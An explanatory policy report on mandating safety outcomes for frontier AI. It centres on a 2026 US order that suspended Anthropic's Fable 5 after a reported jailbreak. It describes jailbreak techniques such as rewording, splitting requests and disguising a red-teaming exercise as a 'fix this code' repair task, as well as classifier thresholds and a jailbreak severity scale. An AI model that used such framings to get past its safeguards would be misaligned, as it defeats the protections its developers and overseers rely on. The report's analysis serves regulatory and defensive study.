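# Government demands that AI developers guarantee safety outcomes before release: what the law allows and what engineering can deliver

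## What it means to mandate a safety outcome

A government worried about misuse of an artificial intelligence (AI) model can order the developer to test the model for misuse and publish the results. It can also order the developer to make misuse impossible. A developer that tests and publishes has complied with the first order even if the results are bad, but it has violated the second once someone gets the model to help with a crime, regardless of how much testing it did.

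An outcome-based obligation is a duty to achieve a specified result, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers, by whatever means the developer chooses. A process-based obligation is a duty to carry out specified steps, such as testing, documenting and reporting, whatever the result. Safety law has long used both, and governments now apply both to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In June 2026 a US government order took Claude Fable 5, a frontier model from the American company Anthropic, offline. Anthropic understood the reason to be a suspected way around the model's protections (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

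### Rules for plans, methods and results

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies safety rules by whether they regulate a firm's planning, its actions or its outputs, which include injuries and pollution as well as goods for sale. A performance-based rule, another name for an outcome-based obligation, specifies which outputs must or must not occur. A management-based rule, the main form of process-based obligation, regulates planning by requiring the firm to look for its own hazards, write procedures against them and keep checking that the procedures work. A technology-based rule regulates the firm's actions by prescribing equipment or a method.

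An order to test and publish the results is a process duty. Coglianese and Lazer treat a duty to gather and disclose information as a basic form of management-based regulation if it is meant to change how managers behave.

In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry firms to identify the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where they can control them, set a limit for each point and keep records. The firms choose the limits and the equipment. Rules that require an outcome are far older. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003), a summary of a workshop of US regulators and academics, traces the idea to the Code of Hammurabi, which required a builder to make the walls of a house solid. A rule can instead prescribe a technique. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of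 requiring AI developers to fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

Regulations often mix the types. The US Federal Railroad Administration prescribes an impact-absorbing design for train cars and also sets how much of the impact the cars must absorb in a crash test. Outcome duties also vary in precision. A regulator can require a railway to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard or, more precisely, to keep them at least three feet from the track. The loosest version is "Be safe," which a saying often heard at the Federal Aviation Administration called the purest performance standard, according to a paper from the Mercatus Center, a US research centre.

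### When each kind of duty works

Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm can generally work out how to reach a social goal more easily than the government can, but lacks a motive to spend money on it or share what it knows. The choice of rule then depends on how much it costs the government to measure the output (or a proxy that tracks it closely), and on how much firms differ from one another and change over time.

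When outcomes are easy to measure, an outcome duty is viable and will usually cost less than a prescribed technique, because each firm can look for its own cheapest way to comply. When firms are alike and their technology is stable, a regulator can realistically find one good technique and prescribe it to all of them. Both approaches run into trouble when outputs are hard to measure and firms differ, and Coglianese and Lazer find the strongest case for management-based rules under those conditions.

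An outcome duty needs a result that someone can measure, a regulator able to check the measurement, and a firm that knows better than the regulator how to achieve the result. Factory smoke can meet these conditions, since a monitor in the chimney records emissions continuously. Nuclear meltdowns are too rare to count, so the regulator has to rely on predictions from computer models, which leave out scenarios and build in assumptions. One participant in the workshop that Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead summarised warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm presents its data and models so that its preferred design appears to work.

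Frontier AI easily meets the condition about knowledge. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes an information gap between regulators and developers that affects all AI systems and is worse for those that companies use only in-house. A regulator may be unable to establish that these in-house systems exist.

Safety outcomes are hard to mandate because they are hard to measure. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that the harmful outputs of AI are often too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outside regulator to monitor. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) accepts minimum performance standards for a task such as medical scan analysis, where an examiner can score people and machines objectively, but finds no generally agreed metric for most human activities. The European Union's AI Act addresses performance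 through proxies such as accuracy and robustness. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) judges these proxies well suited to image recognition but awkward for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, because many of those tasks have no single correct answer.

The misuse that governments fear most is hard to measure directly, which makes it more like a nuclear meltdown than emissions from a chimney. A regulator can count how often a model refuses a list of dangerous requests, but the refusal rate is only a proxy for the attacks that would follow. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead describe the same difficulty with emission limits. To set the right limit, a regulator has to know how much harm a given dose does, and often it doesn't know.

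Checking is a separate problem from measuring, because a developer may have good measurements that no outsider can reproduce. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims now in demand. It defines the "audit gap" as the difference between the access to a model needed to prove a safety claim and the access an independent verifier has. Agreements that give verifiers controlled access could close some of these gaps, but for others the tools now in wide use are not good enough even with access.

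### What a government can ask a developer to restrict

A government that demands developers prevent misuse can target what a model can do, what it will answer, or who may use it. Suppose a model can find software flaws and write programs that exploit them, and a government wants to stop it from helping with cyberattacks.

To restrict the ability, the developer has to change the model itself. It can filter descriptions of attack methods out of the training data, or try to make the finished model unlearn them. This is difficult because of dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or ability can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. An engineer repairing a flaw needs much the same analysis as a thief exploiting it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, warns in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that removing all dual-use content would severely degrade a model's usefulness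 in science, medicine and security. A user may also be able to restore the missing knowledge by including it in a request or training the model further.

A developer can instead leave the ability in place and restrict the model's answers. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan requests or answers and block those they flag as harmful. Refusal training, classifiers, access limits and user monitoring make up a model's safeguards, the measures to stop people from using its dangerous abilities.

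A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. The user might reword a forbidden request, split it into innocent-looking steps or hide it in an unrelated context. Some jailbreaks yield only a single answer, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, such as every kind of help with hacking. Developers look for both kinds through red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards.

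Stricter safeguards produce more false positives, which are harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. A developer who sets a classifier to catch more attacks will generally also block more harmless requests from students and network administrators. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as an inherent trade-off in detection, although better classifiers can make it less severe.

Restrictions on access leave the model's ability intact and still let some people get the answers. A developer can verify identities, release a model in stages, or reserve a less guarded version for users it trusts. In one of the Forum's examples, a verified medical researcher working on vaccines gets a model with fewer limits on discussing pathogens. The rule's effectiveness then depends on how well the developer can tell a real researcher from an impostor.

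A government that mandates a safety outcome also has to decide what counts as harmful help. The usual measure is uplift, the help a model gives a wrongdoer beyond what other available tools give. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how to measure uplift for biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare success rates. A model that repeats a public hacking manual gives almost no uplift, though a classifier might well block the answer. A ban on harmful answers would therefore prohibit some models that a ban on uplift would allow.

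### Zero failures, a number, or "no unreasonable risk"

Outcome duties also differ in how much they demand. For help with cyberattacks, a legislature could choose among wordings like these.

| Strength of the duty | How the rule could read | What would prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Zero failures | No user shall be able to obtain help with a cyberattack from the model. | One working jailbreak |
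| Numerical threshold | The model shall give such help on no more than 1 in 1,000 requests in an official test. | A measured rate above the limit |
| No unreasonable risk | No developer shall release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of helping with a cyberattack. | Evidence that the risk was greater than the developer could justify |

The zero-failure rule is the easiest to understand but the hardest to satisfy. Developers cannot prove compliance with any finite amount of red-teaming, because the next prompt may succeed, and a single success proves a breach. The rule also treats a narrow jailbreak the same as a universal one unless its drafters distinguish between them. Because the same security information can help both defenders and attackers, a cautious developer might comply by making its model refuse all security questions.

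A numerical threshold tolerates some failures and lets governments and developers calculate how much testing it requires. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that *n* randomly drawn test requests reveal no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance drops below 5 per cent only when *n* reaches about 3,000. A test of 1,000 requests with no failures is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 3 in 1,000. The calculation holds only for requests like those in the test, so it does not cover attackers, who choose their requests deliberately.

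Firms can also optimise for the metric instead of the safety it is meant to measure. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a mathematical study of how to enforce rules from limited samples, finds that some attractive requirements, such as a minimum accuracy for the worst-served subgroup, let providers game the test through randomisation. More simply, a model that refuses everything passes any limit on harmful answers, so a sensible rule also limits false positives, where the model refuses harmless requests.

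"No unreasonable risk" avoids the false precision but leaves whoever applies the standard to decide which risks are unreasonable. Courts judge such open-ended duties by asking what other people would have done, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that judges cannot do this for an AI system's decisions. For the interim, it suggests requiring the system to perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. That helps with a driving system or a diagnostic tool, but much less with a model that thousands of strangers are trying to trick into writing attack code. The natural comparison there is with what other developers do.

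Much then depends on how the required level of safety is set. The workshop participants distinguished standards based on an acceptable level of risk from standards based on what known technology can achieve. A developer with the best available safeguards meets a technology-based standard no matter what those safeguards fail to stop, but it may still fail a risk-based standard, which would keep the model off the market.

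Frontier developers already make this kind of judgement voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) explains that their safety frameworks set thresholds at which a company may pause deployment or further development until it has sufficient protections in place. For cyberattacks, the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that it can be hard to set these thresholds and decide which safeguards are sufficient. A regulator with less information would face the same decisions.

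### The case for each duty

Supporters of outcome duties argue that the developer should carry the burden of finding out how to make its model safe, because it understands the model best and earns the revenue from releasing it. A duty that specifies only the result lets the firm change its methods as the technology changes and gives it a reason to use a cheaper safeguard if it finds one. Schuett and colleagues start from similar premises, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that do not match the public interest. They recommend starting with high-level principles under close oversight, for instance that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge grows, which is far from requiring zero failures. They accept that principles give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce.

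Supporters of process duties reply that requiring a result is of little use when nobody knows how to guarantee it. A developer can already red-team its system, document the findings and correct the problems it finds, and an inspector can check that it did. Coglianese and Crum compare such duties to a dog's leash, which allows movement but needs a person holding the other end. They cite reductions in toxic air pollution in US states that required prevention planning, and falls in foodborne illness after regulators required hazard plans. They also accept outcome tests for narrow products such as a car's AI-assisted brakes, which they say should pass the same test as any other brakes.

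However, firms can meet process duties without making anything safer. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write plans for reducing them, but when Coglianese and Lazer studied the law, it did not require firms to follow the plans. *Position* describes a similar danger in AI, where a provider can satisfy the letter of a statute through self-attestation and paperwork while outsiders still cannot check its safety claim. Some of the workshop participants made a related complaint that prescribed techniques can serve as a "fig leaf" over a level of safety that nobody has examined.

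Experience in other industries had not settled the dispute when Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead wrote. They searched the literature and asked colleagues for a systematic study comparing performance standards with the alternatives, and found none. Several participants thought performance standards were probably better than design standards in the vast majority of situations.

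## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had the strongest safeguards the company had yet applied to a model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. On 12 June the US Commerce Department placed export controls on both, and Anthropic cut off all users worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

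### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

Anthropic states that the US government, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), private testers and its own teams spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming Fable's safeguards before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. In the month before release, the company also doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

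Researchers at Amazon then found a way past them. They got Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The method seems to have been simple. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, they presented a red-teaming exercise as a repair job, with a prompt that reportedly amounted to "fix this code".

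Accounts differ on what happened between Amazon's discovery and the order. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says that researchers at Amazon and several other companies jailbroke the model within days of its release, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model". Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak, and that the order, which arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time, contained no specific details of the security concern. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic heard of the problem in conversation, judged it minor and left the model running while it waited for more evidence.

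The order barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from accessing the models, wherever those people were. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed online. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the extension of export controls to AI models, and to providing access to them, unprecedented.

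### The written order and the reported demand

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the central passage. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the Mythos or Fable models to any destination worldwide or to any foreign person. The requirement also covered "deemed" exports, which means sharing the technology with a foreign national inside the United States.

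Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter was secret, came without warning and in effect withdrew a technology globally. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to the same essay.

Bloomberg reported that Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary and only cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Reuters, in a report carried by the Miami Herald, interpreted the same passage as the explanation, saying officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Lutnick identified the type of user that concerned him but did not mention the jailbreak that, by most accounts, had prompted the letter.

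On 17 June, Hugo Lowell reported a much stronger demand in WIRED. Citing unnamed officials, he wrote that the guardrails must be impossible to circumvent, which would allow no failures.

The condition does not appear in the passages that news organisations quoted from the 12 June letter and a second letter of 26 June, or in Lutnick's public statement of 30 June, so it remains a report of what officials wanted. It may well have been their position in the talks, since Fortune (2026) also attributed the order to fear that users could circumvent the guardrails. But the licence requirement set no safety standard. Anthropic could have complied indefinitely by denying foreigners access, without improving any safeguards. Even with perfect safeguards, it would still have needed the department to grant a licence or withdraw the letter before giving foreigners access.

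This left Anthropic to infer what would satisfy the government. In its 12 June statement, the company objected to the standard it thought officials were applying. It wrote that recalling a commercial model over one narrow potential jailbreak would, if applied as a general rule, "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

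S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Members of Congress had already written to Lutnick on 18 June that his action on a single model raised important questions for the wider US AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

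### How strong was each side's case?

The order looks most defensible if one accepts Anthropic's claims about Mythos. If a developer advertises a model as better at breaking software than nearly every human expert, then releases the same model to the public behind filters, those filters become a matter of national security. Techzine's commentary makes this point with some irony, saying that Washington treated the model as the cyber-weapon Amodei had suggested it was. The article also repeats a remark that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, had Mythos breaking into classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours".

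The filters had also failed quickly. The NSA reportedly found that Fable's guardrails could be disabled. Anthropic had conceded in advance that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, so it was little reassurance to a worried official that nobody had found one yet. The government considered the repair Anthropic's job. Officials could insist on a better classifier without knowing how to build one, which is the usual argument for requiring a result and leaving the method to the firm.

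Anthropic's main reply was about uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what attackers can already do. It tested other models on the material in Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. If that is right, taking Fable offline took a tool away from defenders without depriving attackers of anything. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes uncertainty among allied countries whose cyber capabilities the removal had stunted.

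These tests come from a party to the dispute. The nearest thing to an outside check came from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the firm Luta Security, who read the White House's report on the jailbreak. Anthropic gave her the copy, but she said the company was not paying her. In passages that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, she says that the prompts worked "because they were defensive requests", and that a developer cannot remove the model's ability to answer such requests without making it worse at fixing bugs and verifying patches. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted knowing very little of the specifics.

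The comparison with weaker models shows that the flaws Amazon's researchers obtained were ordinary. It leaves open whether the same prompt would have produced only ordinary flaws when used on harder software, and neither side's public statements settle that question. Anthropic says the technique unlocked one borderline behaviour, routine defensive work that Fable blocks out of caution, and exposed no ability specific to Mythos. An official could reasonably have wanted to see that claim tested on other code before accepting it, but there was little time to do so three days after launch, with an order already in force.

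The evidence up to the end of June favoured Anthropic on universal jailbreaks, though it came mostly from the company itself, which knew of none. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, notes that a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable with unusual characters and fictional framing, but it treats the jailbreak as alleged.

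The US Commerce Department has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their view would carry more weight than Anthropic's, but the public has it only second-hand. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the revised safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber states that CAISI also independently verified the success rate of Anthropic's repair, which Anthropic did not claim. If CAISI did judge the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, one part of the Commerce Department thought highly of protections that another part had just treated as inadequate.

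### The terms of the return

Mythos 5, the less guarded product, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief compute officer that joint work on the risks had "yielded significant progress" and that the company could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations. This sequence makes sense if the government cared about who could use the model, because limiting access to a short list of approved American users keeps foreign intelligence services out without a classifier. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Lutnick's letter also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards for security assessments.

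Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement, which refers to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion is the export-control term for goods ending up with the wrong user. On the same day, Anthropic repeated that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any AI model. Neither Lutnick nor Anthropic claimed that the guardrails had become impossible to circumvent.

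Anthropic delivered a new classifier, trained in close contact with the government to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks that specific technique in over 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8.

The figure is Anthropic's own and covers one technique, and the company did not say how many attempts it was based on. A rate of 99 per cent would also not stop a patient attacker by itself. If one attempt in 100 gets through and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. However, Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but without enough detail to help an attacker. The company also keeps customer data for 30 days and monitors it for misuse, so it might notice a user who tries the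 same trick 100 times.

The classifier works alongside a "safety margin" that Anthropic had already built into Fable at launch. Without a margin, a classifier would start blocking cybersecurity requests at the point where they become ambiguous. Anthropic sets the threshold well within the range of harmless requests, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get an answer. Fable's margin was larger than that of any earlier launch.

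The margin catches more harmful requests and limits what some jailbreaks can obtain. A trick that makes a request look slightly safer than it is may get it past the classifier, but the user will probably receive only something Anthropic blocked out of caution. Anthropic calls such jailbreaks minor and says every Fable jailbreak reported by 30 June was of this kind, including Amazon's.

In early July Anthropic published what the classifiers should and should not stop.

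- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, malware development and the sabotage of power or water systems, which Fable should always refuse.
- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing and writing exploits. Security professionals do this work daily, but Fable blocks it until Anthropic has better ways to confirm who is asking.
- Low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Fable allows many of these requests and still blocks a large fraction of them as part of the margin.
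- Benign use, such as debugging and applying patches, where a block is probably a false positive.

Anthropic wants Fable to refuse to find vulnerabilities that no other widely available model could find, and to help with those that many models could. This allows defenders to use Fable for ordinary repairs. It also means that nobody can tell from a request alone whether Fable should answer it, because that depends on what rival models can do at the time.

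Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gave no false-positive rate. Resilient Cyber's article includes an example from its own drafting. A request to Fable for recent research on jailbreaks triggered the classifier, and Opus 4.8 took over the conversation.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. Before broadly releasing a model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies expanded early access to test the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic engineers on hand. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks quickly and share its fixes for independent testing. It will set up teams and supply computing power for joint research. It will also work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard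 for security and evaluation. These commitments partly extended nearly two years of cooperation on testing and partly drew on a presidential order of 2 June about advanced AI.

The government reportedly demanded guardrails that nobody could circumvent, but it ended up with a high block rate for one known technique and a set of promises about process. It is unclear which of these persuaded Lutnick. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the controls were lifted after the new guardrails were in place, but Lutnick's statement did not specify a threshold that other developers could aim for. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". According to Techzine, OpenAI chose a staggered release for its GPT-5.6 models, apparently because the episode had unsettled it.

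### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Much of the June dispute was about how serious Amazon's finding was, and the two sides had no common way to rate it. Anthropic responded with a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

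| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other models or tools already give the same help | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many distinct offensive tasks |
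| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort separates knowing the trick from running an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success within a try or two |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the trick | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills. A jailbreak that greatly helps an expert hacker but takes a specialist in language models to operate scores high on capability gain and low on ease.

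The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) lists some of Anthropic's worked examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is a CJS-4, while a database attack found in common tutorials is a CJS-0.

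Assessors may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They may raise it, for example, when a narrow jailbreak has exposed a serious, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, when no quick fix exists, or when the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a very common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find it that month, so a jailbroken model that did would have given an attacker a capability nobody else had, and the jailbreak would rate as severe. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same output today would add no capability and the jailbreak would rate CJS-0.

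On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would get the same result. If weaker models could do everything Fable did, the capability gain is zero and the scoring stops. The scale would never consider ease of use or discovery, although "Fix this code" is about as easy to use and to discover as a prompt can be. The scale thus builds in the argument that Anthropic had made in June, and a government that accepted it would have had no reason to act. The argument could still be right, since blocking help that anyone can get elsewhere stops few attackers and inconveniences many defenders. But the moving baseline is a problem for a regulator. Each time some developer releases a capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model are rated less severe, even though more people can now do harm.

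Resilient Cyber considers the scale's four axes a solid foundation but objects that they ignore where the model is running. The same jailbreak matters far more in a model with autonomous access to a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Two decades of CVSS suggest that this omission causes problems in practice. Organisations ranked repairs by severity scores alone, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency eventually replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with a method that considers context.

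The newsletter also objects that the companies maintaining the scale would be grading failures of their own products. It would prefer that the scale be maintained by an organisation such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of the scoring project and acknowledges the bias. Techzine was blunter about Anthropic's motives and saw the company as trying to write the rules for its whole industry.

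In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kumari, *Explained*), published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* finds it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though Anthropic's involvement is unconfirmed. The framework scores nearly the same four qualities as the draft, each from zero to three, and groups them into severity (capability gain and scope) and likelihood (ease of deployment and of discovery). The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

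The Forum gives capability gain even more influence over the result by using it as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A score of three means the jailbroken model performs about as well in an attack as it would with no safeguards. A zero means the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. The Forum stresses that such a jailbreak may still be harmful, so developers should still deal with it through their platform policies and ordinary security ratings.

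## Whether export-control law can carry a safety demand

The US Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) to get a new classifier and a set of promises from Anthropic. The act lets the government decide which foreigners may receive American goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, but it sets no standard for product safety. *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that the department's order stretched laws on transfers of sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model.

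### How a letter can impose a licence

The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021) requires the President to control exports of "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. The purposes include keeping items from hostile military programmes and from people who plan to disrupt critical infrastructure, so a model that helps with cyberattacks is a natural concern. The Commerce Department applies this law through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally publishes a list of controlled items, which companies check to see whether they need a licence for a particular country.

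The Act lets the department impose a licence requirement without using the list, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no draft rule or public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before publishing a wider restriction.

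Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. A wilful violation of the Act carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The civil fine is up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If each foreign customer counted as a separate violation, Anthropic could hardly have risked ignoring the letter and contesting it only once the government brought a case.

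Under the Act, an export is either sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The regulations call the second kind a deemed export and treat it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer on a work visa, it has exported that technology to India. US permanent residents and certain protected groups, such as refugees, do not count as foreign persons. Because of the deemed-export rule, Anthropic could not have complied just by blocking internet addresses outside the United States.

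### The two grounds in the letter

Lutnick cited one section of the Act and one of the regulations. The section of the Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817, concerns "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Subsection (a) creates an ongoing process in which several departments identify these technologies. They must consider how far other countries have developed each one and how controls would affect its development in the United States, and they must allow a period for public comment. Section 4817(b)(1) requires the Secretary to control the technologies "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". He may use interim controls, such as informing a person that a licence is required.

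The government would argue that interim controls exist for emergencies, and that a power to send a private letter would be of little use if the Secretary had to finish a public consultation first. It could also cite BIS's 2018 request for comments on AI as one of 14 categories of technology that might need control.

But the interim power applies to technology that the departments have already identified, and a request for comments on AI in general does not identify a specific technology. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* reports that BIS stopped sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" because the sorting had sometimes delayed controls. It now calls them all "Section 1758 technology", after the section's number in the original Act, but it must still identify the technology. The members of Congress who wrote to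 Lutnick on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans, asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, what authority he had to bypass it. Unless the department can show that it followed that process, this ground looks weak.

The second ground, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), has no identification step. *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to inform a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" of any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. These include China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela, along with embargoed states such as Iran and North Korea.

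The facts help the government here. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record supports a finding of risk, given the models' reported offensive abilities. The government could also argue that only a worldwide rule would be effective for an online service, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account that appears to belong to someone in Canada. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, inadvertently supports this argument by pointing out that a commercial VPN, which disguises a user's location, easily defeats location checks.

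The order does not clearly fit the risk. "Military-intelligence end use" is defined narrowly, as work such as developing, operating or repairing items on the US Munitions List or in certain other military categories. Searching a foreign company's network for flaws may not qualify. The government can avoid that problem by relying on who the user is, since the rule also covers diversion to bodies such as the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. It still has to explain how "specific exports" can mean every export to every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls a country-specific rule an odd choice for such an order, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for it.

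### Is an answer to a prompt an export?

Both grounds apply only if Anthropic exports something when a foreigner uses Fable. The answer changes with what one treats as the controlled item.

| Possible controlled item | What a foreign user receives | Main difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned | Nothing, because the weights stay on the company's servers | The control would reach foreign staff and almost no customers |
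| Access to the running model | Use of an online service | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside export control |
| The model's answers | Information, some of which could help an attacker | Officials would have to identify which answers they control |

A model's weights are legally the easiest thing to control under export law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the actual technology item because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. A control limited to the weights would not have affected Fable's foreign customers, but it would have denied access to some of the engineers who could repair the model's safeguards.

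The order mainly restricted access to the running model, which is the hardest part to call an export. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. Critics infer from the bill that the department lacked this power in June, although Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power an agency already claims.

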